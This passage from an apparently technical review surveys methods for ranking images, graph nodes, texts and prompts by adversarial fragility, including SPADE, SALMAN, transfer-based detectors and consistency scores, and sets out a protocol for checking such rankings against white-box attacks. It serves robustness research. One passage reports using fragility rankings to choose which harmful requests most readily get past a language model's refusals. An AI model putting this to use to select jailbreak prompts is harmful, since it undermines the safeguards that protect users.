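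The tests of these changes also bear on the original method. Cheng and colleagues selected the 1% of nodes ranked most stable and the 1% ranked least stable, perturbed the graph, and measured how similar the outputs were before and after, with 1 meaning that their direction was unchanged. With plain nearest-neighbour graphs, both groups had a similarity of 0.89 after changes to edges and 0.96 after random noise in the features. When they skipped the dimension reduction and used the original Cora graph under Nettack, an attack designed for graphs, the ranking was backwards, with a similarity of 0.90 for the "stable" nodes and 0.96 for the "unstable" ones. With the full method, these became 0.99 and 0.90.

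SPADE uses plain nearest-neighbour graphs, a type of input graph that the same researchers found failed in this setting. Such graphs might suit images better than citation networks, but the image results don't establish that.

The strongest evidence for SAGMAN's ranking comes from attacks on 40 nodes per dataset, selected by Nettack's own rule, by a ranking of the model's confidence, or by SAGMAN. The table gives the percentage of nodes misclassified after Nettack and after FGA, a gradient-based attack.

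| Citation network | Attack | Nettack's rule | Confidence | SAGMAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Nettack | 72.5 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Cora | FGA | 85.0 | 77.5 | 97.5 |
| Cora-ML | Nettack | 75.0 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| Cora-ML | FGA | 85.0 | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| Citeseer | Nettack | 80.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 |
| Citeseer | FGA | 87.5 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| PubMed | Nettack | 75.0 | 75.0 | 82.5 |
| PubMed | FGA | 87.5 | 92.5 | 95.0 |

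The nodes SAGMAN chose were the easiest to attack in all eight comparisons. The test included the confidence baseline, which a new fragility score needs to beat. Some margins were small. On Citeseer and PubMed under FGA, SAGMAN beat confidence by a single node, or 2.5 points.

The ranking also distinguishes the most stable nodes from the rest better than it distinguishes the least stable. When Cheng and colleagues added moderate random noise to the features of all PubMed nodes, the outputs of the most stable fifth changed by an average KL divergence of 0.09. The average was 0.16 for the middle three-fifths and 0.19 for the least stable fifth. With less noise, it was 0.03 for both of these groups. An evaluator looking for the most fragile nodes would want the ranking to separate the least stable fifth most clearly.

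*SALMAN* (2025) extends distance mapping distortion to language models, and counts pairs whose distance collapses as well as pairs whose distance expands.

The methods' own developers ran all of these tests. No other group appears to have checked SPADE's ranking of individual inputs against attacks or estimates of the minimum adversarial perturbation. The SPADE paper, by Cheng and colleagues, has drawn little follow-up work. Its page on the Stevens Institute of Technology's site lists 11 citations in the Scopus database of academic publications.

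## Predicting fragility without querying the target model

SPADE needs the target's output for every input. An evaluator may not have these outputs, for instance before a company launches a service, or when suspicious requests would get an account blocked. The evaluator can then study only other models that do the same task, or the pictures themselves. These methods assume that inputs fragile on some models tend to be fragile on others.

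### Why adversarial examples transfer

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, even if the two have different architectures or training data, a property called transferability. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) puts the usual transfer success rate in earlier work at around 30% to 70%.

Similar gradients explain part of it. Let g_T and g_S be the gradients of the target's and the surrogate's loss at an input, and suppose that the target's loss is roughly linear nearby. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient for an L2 distance of ε raises the target's loss by

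ε ‖g_T‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Following the target's own gradient would raise it by ε‖g_T‖, so the transferred attack keeps a fraction cos θ of the effect. With a cosine of 0.2, it needs a perturbation five times as long to do the same damage. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) calls this cosine gradient alignment. It names two other factors: the size of the target's gradient, and how much the surrogate's loss changes when the surrogate learns from a different training set.

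The gradients may align because of the training data. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that models learn "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can alter. Models with different architectures would learn the same patterns from similar data.

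But some of a perturbation's effect is specific to one model. *Adversarial Example Decomposition* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2018) splits perturbations into parts that depend on the architecture, the data and the random starting weights. The part that depends on the starting weights transferred poorly to every other model.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that two classifiers that rarely disagree share adversarial perturbations, provided the images are drawn from a certain kind of generative model. If the classifiers disagree on a fraction δ of images, the guaranteed probability that one perturbation fools both is only 2δ lower than the guarantee for a single classifier. The result applies to images drawn at random, so it doesn't identify the fragile ones.

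A fragility ranking carries over from one model to another if the inputs' distances to the decision boundary follow the same order in both, even if perturbations don't transfer. For example, two models could place their boundaries at the same distance from each image but in perpendicular directions. Both would rank the images the same way, although the smallest perturbation that fools one model would not fool the other.

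Katzir and Elovici's experiments give some indirect support for this. They trained 101 networks on MNIST that differed only in their random starting weights, and used one as the surrogate. For each of 1,000 images, they made 100 adversarial examples with a version of HopSkipJump, then measured the share of the other 100 networks that each example fooled. That share had a standard deviation of 0.02 among examples made from the same image, but 0.18 over all examples. On CIFAR-10, with 100 images, the figures were 0.19 and 0.45. Whether an example transfers therefore depends more on the image than on the perturbation.

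### A detector trained on other models

Raina and Gales tried to predict which images are attackable and which are robust on a model their detector has no access to. Their method has four steps.

1. **Models.** Take three "seen" models (a VGG-19, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet) and keep a fourth, a WideResNet, as the unseen target.
2. **Labels.** Use FGSM to find the smallest perturbation that fools each seen model on 10,000 images held back from its training. Mark an image as attackable on that model if the size is below 0.05.
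3. **Detectors.** For each seen model, train a small network with one hidden layer. Its input is the seen model's internal features for an image, and its output is the probability that the image is attackable.
4. **Score.** For a new image, average the three probabilities.

They trained a second set of detectors in the same way to find robust images. (They also raise the average to a power, because fewer images are attackable on every model as the number of models grows. This doesn't change the order of the images.)

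The comparison is with two confidence scores. One averages the confidence of the three seen models. The other is the target's own confidence, which takes one query per image and so has an advantage over the detector. Raina and Gales grade all three with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged images that really are attackable, and recall is the share of attackable images that the method flags. The first table gives F1 scores for finding attackable images among the 10,000 test images, with FGSM as the attack.

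| Images to find | Data | Target's confidence | Seen models' confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attackable on the target | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| attackable on all four models | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| attackable on the target but not on all three seen models | CIFAR-10 | 0.239 | 0.209 | 0.206 |
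| | CIFAR-100 | 0.263 | 0.261 | 0.271 |
| attackable on the target alone | CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The detector is barely better than averaging the seen models' confidence, which needs no training. For robust images the differences are much larger.

| Images to find | Data | Target's confidence | Seen models' confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
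| robust on the target | CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
| robust on all four models | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |
| robust on the target but not on all three seen models | CIFAR-10 | 0.486 | 0.485 | 0.422 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.119 | 0.141 | 0.286 |
| robust on the target alone | CIFAR-10 | 0.300 | 0.288 | 0.254 |
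| | CIFAR-100 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.055 |

Raina and Gales also tested the FGSM-trained detectors against perturbation sizes from PGD, with lower thresholds. On CIFAR-10, the detector identified images attackable on the target with an F1 of 0.797, compared with 0.776 for the seen models' confidence and 0.694 for the target's own confidence. For images robust on all four models, the detector's F1 was only 0.048 on CIFAR-10. It was 0.233 on CIFAR-100, where neither confidence measure had an F1 above 0.006.

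The evaluation lacks a simple baseline, which is to attack each new image on all three seen models and average the perturbation sizes. This would be easy to add because the detector already has to run all three models on each image, and the evaluator has their gradients. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the detector predicts fragility better than the surrogate attacks it learned from or just needs less compute.

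### Universal and model-specific fragility

Raina and Gales call an image universally attackable if it is attackable on every model they consider. An image has model-specific fragility if it is attackable on the target but not on some of the other models. Surrogates should reveal universally attackable images but miss most images with model-specific fragility. Consistent with this, F1 scores fall from about 0.7 or 0.8 to about 0.01 or 0.02 for images attackable only on the target.

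The lowest scores are easy to misread because F1 depends on how common the images being detected are. If a share p of the images are attackable, flagging every image gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Raina and Gales report the best F1 over all cut-offs, including the one that flags everything, so their scores can't be lower than this. A score of 0.006 therefore means that at most 0.3% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or about 30, were attackable on the target alone. For CIFAR-100, the limit is about 90.

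The detector fails on images that are attackable only on the target. With PGD, the detector and both confidence scores all got exactly 0.012 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on CIFAR-100, as they would if they could do no better than flag every image. But there were very few such images. If half of all images were attackable on each model and the four models were unrelated, one image in 16 (6%) would be attackable on the target alone. The actual share was at most 0.3%, which is strong evidence that fragility is largely shared, at least among four convolutional networks trained on the same data.

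By the same arithmetic, the detector's results on universally robust images are more impressive. These images make up at most 1.3% of the CIFAR-100 test set, so flagging every image would score no more than 0.026, while the detector scored 0.565.

The main weakness of this experiment for ranking is its threshold. A perturbation of 0.05 is nearly 13 steps of 1/255, and as many as half of the CIFAR-10 images may count as attackable. An evaluator looking for the 100 most fragile images needs the order within that group, which these F1 scores don't measure. The rank correlations that Raina and Gales report don't show whether the order under one attack carries over from one model to another, since they compare two attacks on a single model.

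### Ranking by expected transferability

*Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) ranks the attacked images instead of the originals. It considers an attacker who has only a few attempts and wants to choose the adversarial examples most likely to work. An evaluator can use the paper's score to rank inputs by making one adversarial example from each, with the same attack and budget for every input.

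They define the expected transferability of an adversarial example x′ with true class y as the probability that it fools a random model f from the set F of models that the target might be:

S(x′) = P(f(x′) ≠ y), with f drawn from F.

The attacker can estimate this by counting how many of a few surrogates x′ fools. With three surrogates, however, the count can take only four values, so many examples tie. Levy and colleagues therefore replace the count with an average of probabilities,

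S(x′) ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ(y | x′)),

where pⱼ(y | x′) is the probability that surrogate j gives the true class. In their experiments, one surrogate produces the adversarial examples with PGD and three others score them. The target's architecture almost always differs from all of theirs.

Levy and colleagues measure success by transferability at k, the share of the k highest-scoring examples that fool the target. They first removed images that were misclassified before the attack. For each dataset, the table gives the range over 25 pairs of attacked surrogate and target. The perturbation budget was 1/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other datasets.

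| Images | All examples (%) | Top 20% (%) | Top 5% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20–60 | 75–98 | 93–100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7–77 | 28–97 | 61–99 |
| chest X-rays | 22–99 | 65–100 | 89–100 |
| road signs | 1–75 | 5–94 | 15–100 |

The results on road signs are weak partly because few examples fool the target. Where only 1% do, even a perfect ranking gets 20% success in the top 5%.

Katzir and Elovici applied a stricter standard when they concluded that predicting whether an example will transfer is "practically impossible", so these results don't necessarily contradict theirs. (Elovici co-wrote both papers.) Katzir and Elovici considered an attacker who can't accept even a 20% risk of failure on one particular example. An evaluator who ranks thousands of inputs can tolerate many individual mistakes if the top of the list is mostly right.

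Levy and colleagues also tried two scores that use only the surrogate that produced the examples: its confidence on the original image, and how much random noise changes that confidence. These gave a useful ranking in only 45 of 100 combinations of architectures, and then only for the single top example. But the winning method uses three more models than these baselines and also uses the attacked image. In Raina and Gales's experiment, the seen models' average confidence identified attackable images nearly as well as the detector did. Averaging the three scoring models' confidence on the *original* images would have shown how much the attack itself contributes.

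These examples become even more useful if the evaluator can later send the target just one query per input, because each success gives an upper bound on that input's minimum perturbation size.

### Counting near-zero gradients

*Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability* (Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues, 2025) scores the original image with a single gradient from a surrogate model. The method computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to every pixel value, sets very small components to zero, and uses the percentage of zeros as the score. Images with a low percentage tend to be fragile.

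The L∞ formula from *DeepFool*, which divides the score gap by the summed gradient magnitudes, suggests why this could work. An attacker can change every pixel value by the full budget, so an image in which many pixel values affect the score gap gives the attacker more ways to close it.

Across their datasets, images with the lowest percentages were on average 34.5% more susceptible to attack than randomly selected images. Karunanayake and colleagues also found that the score carries over between architectures. Choosing which images to attack by this score beat ordinary query-based attacks by 30.4% and surrogate-based attacks by 44.9%. These gains apply to an attacker who is free to choose easy images, so they don't mean the attack itself got stronger.

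The score may partly measure the surrogate's confidence. With two classes, the gradient of the usual training loss is the gradient of the score gap multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. If two images have the same gap gradient but the surrogate gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.999, the second loss gradient is 100 times smaller, so more of its components fall below a fixed threshold. Random selection is a weak baseline for such a score, and the surrogate's confidence would be a better one.

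### How far the choice of surrogate matters

Even the random starting weights of a surrogate can change which examples transfer. Katzir and Elovici trained two CIFAR-10 surrogates that differed only in those weights and ran the same attack on both, starting from the same images. The two sets of examples gave the same outcome on the targets 80% of the time. Excluding examples that fooled no target lowered agreement to 27%.

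That exclusion suits an attacker, who cares only about successes. An evaluator also learns something when both surrogates indicate that an image resists attack, so 27% is too harsh a figure for ranking. The figure is still a good reason to average over several surrogates, as Levy and colleagues and Raina and Gales do.

A surrogate of the wrong type is a more serious problem. Katzir and Elovici tested the MNIST examples from their first experiment on 100 random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees. The examples fooled 74% of the forests on average, compared with 8% of the neural networks. Across individual examples, the two success rates had a correlation of only 0.24, so a ranking by transferability to one type would poorly predict the ranking for the other.

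Among neural networks, it matters a great deal whether the target has been trained to resist attacks. In a study of 181 models, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) ran nine transfer attacks using ordinary and defended surrogates. The table shows the attacks' average increase in the targets' error rates, in percentage points. The ranges cover three defended surrogates of different strength.

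| Images | Target | Ordinary surrogates | Defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 71.4 | 14.7–22.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | defended | 2.5 | 7.2–9.0 |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 33.2 | 5.4–8.2 |
| ImageNet | defended | 1.7 | 3.4–4.4 |

Attacks did best when the surrogate matched the target. Differences in robustness among defended surrogates had little consistent effect. *RobustBlack* (2024) likewise found that matching the surrogate's robustness to the target's can strongly affect attack success.

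Architecture is a less reliable guide for choosing a surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that adversarial examples can transfer poorly between an ordinary and a robust model with the same architecture, and better between robust models with different architectures. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found no architecture that was consistently the best surrogate for commercial cloud services.

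An evaluator who doesn't know whether the target is defended could therefore rank the inputs twice, once with ordinary surrogates and once with defended ones. Inputs near the top of both lists are the safest to call fragile. However, none of these comparisons measures how much the order of inputs changes with the surrogate, and a surrogate whose perturbations transfer badly could still rank inputs well.

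### Scoring the picture alone

Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, dispense with classifiers altogether. Their score, Object Texture Intensity, measures how much texture there is in the part of the picture that shows the object:

OTI(x) = (1/CHW) ‖object(x) ⊙ (f ∗ x)‖₁.

C, H and W are the picture's number of colour channels, height and width. The mask, object(x), is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. f ∗ x is the result of applying a Sobel filter, which compares neighbouring pixels and so responds to edges and fine texture but not to flat areas. ⊙ multiplies the mask and the filtered picture pixel by pixel, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values.

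The score is the share of the picture that the object covers, multiplied by the object's average texture strength. An object that covers 20% of the picture with a texture strength of 0.5 scores 0.1, as does one that covers 40% with a strength of 0.25. A low score means the object is small or weakly textured, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign of fragility.

They offer two explanations. The first is that shrinking or blurring an object removes information the classifier needs and moves the picture towards the decision boundary, so a picture whose object is already small or faint should start out closer to it. The second is that adversarial perturbations tend to have much of their energy in the frequencies that carry medium and fine detail, so an object with strong detail of its own should be harder to disrupt.

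The first explanation compares a picture with a degraded copy of itself, but a ranking compares different pictures, and a smooth white egg may be easier to classify than a heavily textured lizard. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with Nayak and colleagues' flipping frequency, which treats a prediction that depends on fine detail as fragile. A picture can contain a lot of detail that the model doesn't depend on, and OTI can't show whether the model depends on it because OTI is computed without querying a model.

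To test the score, Liang and colleagues ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, used surrogate models to attack the 10% with the lowest OTI, and compared the success rate with the rate for randomly chosen images. They report the gains in per cent but appear to mean percentage points.

| Attack | Gain over random selection |
|---|---|
| one surrogate | 13.39 |
| several surrogates together | 13.55 |
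| one surrogate, aiming for a chosen wrong class | 6.79 |
| one surrogate, adversarially trained targets | 12.24 |

Part of these gains may come from errors that the targets would have made without an attack. Liang and colleagues count successes as a share of all images, and they don't describe removing those that the target already misclassified. They also say that small and faint objects are harder to classify. For example, if a target misclassified 28% of all images but 40% of those with a low OTI, an attack that did nothing would still show a gain of 12 points.

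This matters most for the adversarially trained targets. The defended ImageNet models in Fenaux and colleagues' study misclassified 28.3% of images without any attack, and attacks through ordinary surrogates added only 1.7 points. Liang and colleagues also used an ordinary surrogate against their defended targets. Their usual budget of 10/255 is larger than Fenaux and colleagues' 4/255, so their attacks probably added more errors, but the 12.24-point gain could still consist largely of errors the targets make without an attack. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only images that every compared model classifies correctly before the attack.

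Liang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to measuring the minimum adversarial perturbation. They attacked 1,000 images with ADBA and TtBA, which query the target directly, and found that images with a low OTI needed smaller perturbations. They report averages for groups of images but no rank correlation.

OTI also depends on a good mask. For ImageNet, the mask came from a separate neural network that finds the most prominent object in a picture, so the score still requires a trained model, though not a classifier. In a test on 200 medical images, where the models' task was to outline polyps, the masks were hand-drawn outlines. These are the correct answers to the task, which an evaluator wouldn't have for new images.

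Liang and colleagues compared OTI with only two other scores, its components object size and overall texture. OTI beat both, and object size usually beat texture. They describe Raina and Gales's detector, expected transferability and the zero-gradient percentage as earlier work, but didn't test OTI against any of them, or against a surrogate's confidence.

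## Ranking sentences and prompts

Pictures have a clear measure of fragility: the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest change that causes the model to make an error. Text has no agreed equivalent. An evaluator can darken a pixel slightly, but can edit text only by replacing, inserting, deleting or moving words and characters.

One way to measure the distance between two strings is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. But it is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing "the film is now funny" to "the film is not funny" takes one substitution, yet the meaning changes enough that a model's output should change too. Replacing "film" with "movie" takes five edits and keeps the meaning the same. A useful distance has to reflect meaning, and researchers disagree about how to measure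 that.

*perturber* (2026) notes that each study also writes its own versions of the edits, so robustness figures from different studies aren't directly comparable. It offers a shared catalogue of 68 edits.

A chat model's outputs can also be a problem. The model may answer in free text, with words sampled partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

### Attackable and robust texts

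Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, extended their work on pictures to text classifiers. They start from an attack's rules, which might allow it to replace a word only with a synonym. Among the texts that the rules allow and that change the prediction, they find the one closest to the original. A typical distance is

G(x, x̃) = 1 − hᵀh̃,

where h and h̃ are the embeddings of the original and edited texts. An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning, here scaled to length 1. The distance is zero if the two vectors point the same way.

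Their main attack was TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms. They called a text attackable if the smallest successful attack on it had a distance below 0.15, and robust if that distance was above 0.35. As with images, they trained small detectors on the internal features of three seen models (BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) and tested them on an unseen target, ELECTRA. The table gives F1 scores on 1,820 film reviews and 2,000 tweets.

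| Texts to find | Data | Target's confidence | Seen models' confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attackable on the target | reviews | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.461 |
| | tweets | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.516 |
| attackable on all four models | reviews | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.281 |
| | tweets | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.435 |
| attackable on the target alone | reviews | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.052 |
| | tweets | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
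| robust on the target | reviews | 0.448 | 0.449 | 0.476 |
| | tweets | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.220 |
| robust on all four models | reviews | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.302 |
| | tweets | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.091 |

The detector nearly doubled confidence's F1 score at finding attackable reviews, although it barely beat confidence on images. The two confidence scores are almost identical in most rows, as we would expect if neither did much better than flagging every text.

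The detector's advantage disappeared when Raina and Gales changed the attack. They remeasured the test texts with BAE, which uses a language model to propose replacement words, and lowered the threshold for counting a text as attackable to 0.03. For reviews attackable on all four models, the detector and both confidence scores all got 0.555.

The two attacks rank texts by fragility very differently. On the same model, the Spearman correlation between their rankings was between 0.03 and 0.17, compared with 0.84 to 0.95 for FGSM and PGD on images. Raina and Gales attribute this to the rules about which edits each attack allows. Each of four attacks succeeded on 61% to 85% of the reviews that the models had classified correctly, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98%. TextFooler's distance also includes a comparison of individual words, which BAE's doesn't. Whichever difference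 matters more, a ranking of texts by minimum perturbation holds only for the attack used to produce it.

### SALMAN

*SALMAN* avoids choosing an attack by applying distance mapping distortion, the ratio behind SPADE, to a language model's internal vectors.

1. **Embed.** Run each text through the model. At the first layer and again at the last, combine the attention outputs for all its tokens (words or pieces of words) into one vector, giving more weight to tokens that get more attention.
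2. **Build graphs.** Join each text to its k nearest neighbours by first-layer vector, then weight and prune the edges as in SAGMAN, the version for graph neural networks. Build a second graph from the last-layer vectors.
3. **Score.** For each text p, average over its neighbours q:

SALMAN(p) = (1/|N(p)|) Σ [γ(p, q)³ + γ(p, q)⁻³].

Here γ is a pair's last-layer distance divided by its first-layer distance. A pair with γ = 1 adds 2 to the sum, the minimum. A pair with γ = 2 or γ = ½ adds 8.125. A text therefore counts as fragile whether the model spreads it and its neighbours apart or draws them together.

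Counting collapse as fragility is questionable, because a good sentiment classifier should bring differently worded positive reviews together, which helps it withstand rewording. The researchers tested the collapse term on six combinations of model and dataset. They edited the texts ranked most and least fragile, then measured how similar the model's output embeddings were before and after the edits. Adding the term widened the gap in similarity between the two groups in all six combinations. On RTE, a set of sentence pairs, the gap grew roughly three to five times, but on film reviews it hardly changed for two of the three models.

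The researchers also compared SALMAN with two simpler rankings on GPT-2, an early language model. The Euclidean ranking uses the size of each text's embedding, and the Jacobian ranking uses the model's derivatives. The table gives the average similarity after automated edits for the 1% of texts that each method ranked most robust and the 1% it ranked most fragile. MNLI is another set of sentence pairs.

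| Ranking | Reviews, most robust | Reviews, most fragile | MNLI, most robust | MNLI, most fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.9953 | 0.9986 | 0.9918 | 0.9898 |
| Jacobian | 0.9964 | 0.9965 | 0.9942 | 0.9793 |
| SALMAN | 0.9981 | 0.9772 | 0.9995 | 0.9730 |

SALMAN separates the groups best. On reviews, both alternatives put the groups in the wrong order, although *SALMAN* omits the minus sign from the Euclidean gap of 0.0033.

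This test measures something close to what the score already measures, because both concern distances between the model's internal vectors. It doesn't show how often the model's answer changes. The researchers used different values of k for different models, datasets and types of edit, including 20 for the reviews and 70 for MNLI in this table. If they chose k by looking at the results, SALMAN had an advantage over the other rankings. In a check on GPT-2 with k set to 15, 20 and 30, the fragile reviews always changed more than the robust ones, but the size of the change varied by a factor of two.

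Again, there is no comparison with ranking by confidence. In one test on reviews, edits changed GPT-2's output probabilities by an average KL divergence of 0.19 for the fragile group and less than 0.000001 for the robust group. One would expect a change that small on texts where the model is extremely confident, so ranking by confidence might have found similar groups.

The researchers also ranked and attacked 520 harmful requests, which developers use to test whether models refuse. Attacks succeeded most often on the most fragile tenth, and the success rate fell with each tenth after that. Each tenth contains 52 prompts, so this trend is better evidence than the results for the top 1%, which contains only about five. Success rates for the top 1% ranged from 40% to 60%. They included 48% and 56%, which must come from repeated attempts on the same few prompts, because one attempt on each of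 five prompts can give only multiples of 20%.

SALMAN doesn't change a model's parameters, but it reads the hidden states, so an outsider can't compute its ranking for a closed model. The researchers ranked the prompts with one open model and attacked another. The attack success rate on the top 1% was either the same as with the target's own ranking or 8 percentage points lower. But the top 1% is only five prompts, too few to show that a ranking carries over from one model to another.

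### Asking the same question in different words

With access only to outputs, an evaluator can reword a prompt several times and see whether the answer changes. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, score each question by

C = max n(y) / N,

where N is the number of versions and n(y) is how many of them get answer y. A low C means a fragile question. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, instead use the probability that two randomly chosen versions get the same answer. If six versions get the answers A, A, A, A, B, B, or A, A, A, A, B, C, then C is 0.67 both times. The chance that two different versions agree is 0.47 for the first set and 0.40 for the second.

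Average accuracy can hide this kind of fragility. Ganesh and colleagues tested two Llama models on a medical benchmark, and both got about 35% of questions right. Accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point when the researchers shuffled the answer options, but one model changed its answer on about 60% of the questions and the other on 31%.

Kamal and colleagues found that C varied widely with the type of edit. Across four families of models, it averaged 0.94 for replacing words with near-synonyms, 0.91 for paraphrasing, 0.80 for relabelling the options and 0.41 for reordering them. The figure for reordering may be too low. Kamal and colleagues translated relabelled answers back to the original letters, but don't make clear whether they did the same after reordering. If they compared letters, a model that kept choosing the same option would look inconsistent when that option's letter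 changed.

Different kinds of paraphrase can have opposite effects. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), formal wording raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a test of social bias by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%, although accuracy fell by only 0.12% overall.

A handful of rewordings gives a coarse ranking. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions for about 70% to 85% of questions, so those questions would tie for most robust. With four options and six versions, C can take only five values, so many of the remaining questions would tie too.

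These scores also measure how many rewordings change the answer, not how small a change is enough. If 5% of a question's possible paraphrases change the answer, a random sample of five will include none of them 77% of the time. Searching for the worst wording would be closer to an attack, but *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the worst wording is almost impossible to predict without access to the model.

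*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) comes closer to measuring a minimum perturbation. It applies 4,473 edits to 100 problems and computes a "collapse point" for each family of edits, relative to the model's accuracy on the unedited problems. Because it doesn't compute a collapse point for each problem, it can't rank the problems.

### Real changes and scoring errors

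Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, track whether answers are correct. If q is the share of a question's versions that the model gets right, the total variance in correctness splits into

variance of q across questions + average of q(1 − q).

The first part reflects how hard the questions are, and the second how much correctness changes with the wording. An evaluator could rank individual questions by q(1 − q), which is zero if the model is always right or always wrong and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model answers half the versions correctly. It does not detect switching between wrong answers, but C would.

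Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for up to half of a model's variance. The most damaging word-level edits, such as typos, lowered average accuracy across six multiple-choice benchmarks by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. The most damaging paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. Human and model judges found that 99.8% of the edited questions they checked kept all the crucial information, so changes in meaning explain little of these drops. Random variation could explain some of them, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once.

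Rigid scoring can also make a model look fragile. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2 on science questions with 12 prompt templates. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the templates was 0.28 when they scored the answer options by log-likelihood, but 0.005 when another language model judged its written answers. They conclude that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. The same problem could affect the results of Ganesh and colleagues, who also choose each answer by its likelihood.

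Even with careful scoring, some questions are more sensitive to the template than others. Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 27% of the questions, correctness changed under at least one of the 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the share was 48%. Average accuracy can stay stable because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

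### Random and open-ended answers

An evaluator of free-text answers has to separate the effect of an edit from the answers' ordinary variation. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, do this by sampling.

1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k to the edited one, and compute an embedding of each answer.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of original answers, and of every original answer with every edited one.
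3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the effect size.
4. Shuffle the 2k answers between the two groups many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give an effect at least as large.

In one test, Rauba and colleagues added an instruction to play a role before a healthcare question. For GPT-4, the effect sizes for four medical roles were between 0.20 and 0.25, and none was statistically significant. Playing a comedian gave 0.32, which was significant, but playing a robot from the future gave 0.15. An edit with no detectable effect can therefore score about 0.2, so ranking prompts by effect size would order many of them by chance. More samples would reduce the noise, but each edit already takes k new answers.

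The result also depends on how one measures similarity between answers. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) compared several per-prompt scores with human ratings of consistency, and similarity between sentence embeddings was among the scores that matched those ratings best. A combination of scores based on the model's token probabilities did about as well without needing several answers per prompt, but many services don't return those probabilities.

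Ranking by the model's uncertainty may take less computation here too. Ganesh and colleagues found that the average perplexity of answers, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model that wrote it, differed between stable and sensitive questions on all three of their main benchmarks. They compared averages across 16 models, which doesn't show how well perplexity would rank individual questions. Predicting which rewordings will fail is hard. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), one method did reasonably well on one set of trivia questions but not on a second set, and another method did the reverse.

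## Agreement with white-box evaluation

An evaluator who has the gradients can check a black-box ranking by building a better one to compare it with. Nobody can compute the true minimum perturbation for each input, so the best available reference is the smallest perturbation that any of several strong white-box attacks finds. This is the tightest available upper bound on the true minimum.

A fair test would have five steps.

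1. **Inputs.** Pick one network, one norm and several hundred random inputs that the network classifies correctly.
2. **Reference.** Run several different white-box attacks on every input, and keep the smallest perturbation for each.
3. **Black-box scores.** Score the same inputs with the method under test, within a stated number of queries.
4. **Agreement.** Compute the rank correlation between the two lists, and the top-k precision for a small k.
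5. **Baseline.** Repeat step 4 for the confidence margin, which takes only one query per input.

The attacks in step 2 have to run long enough. To check this, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests doubling the number of steps and confirming that the attack doesn't improve. It also recommends starting from random points near the input, which can shorten the perturbations by 10%. The published comparison of SPADE with CLEVER would fail at step 2, because CLEVER doesn't find actual perturbations.

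### Equal robust accuracy, different fragile inputs

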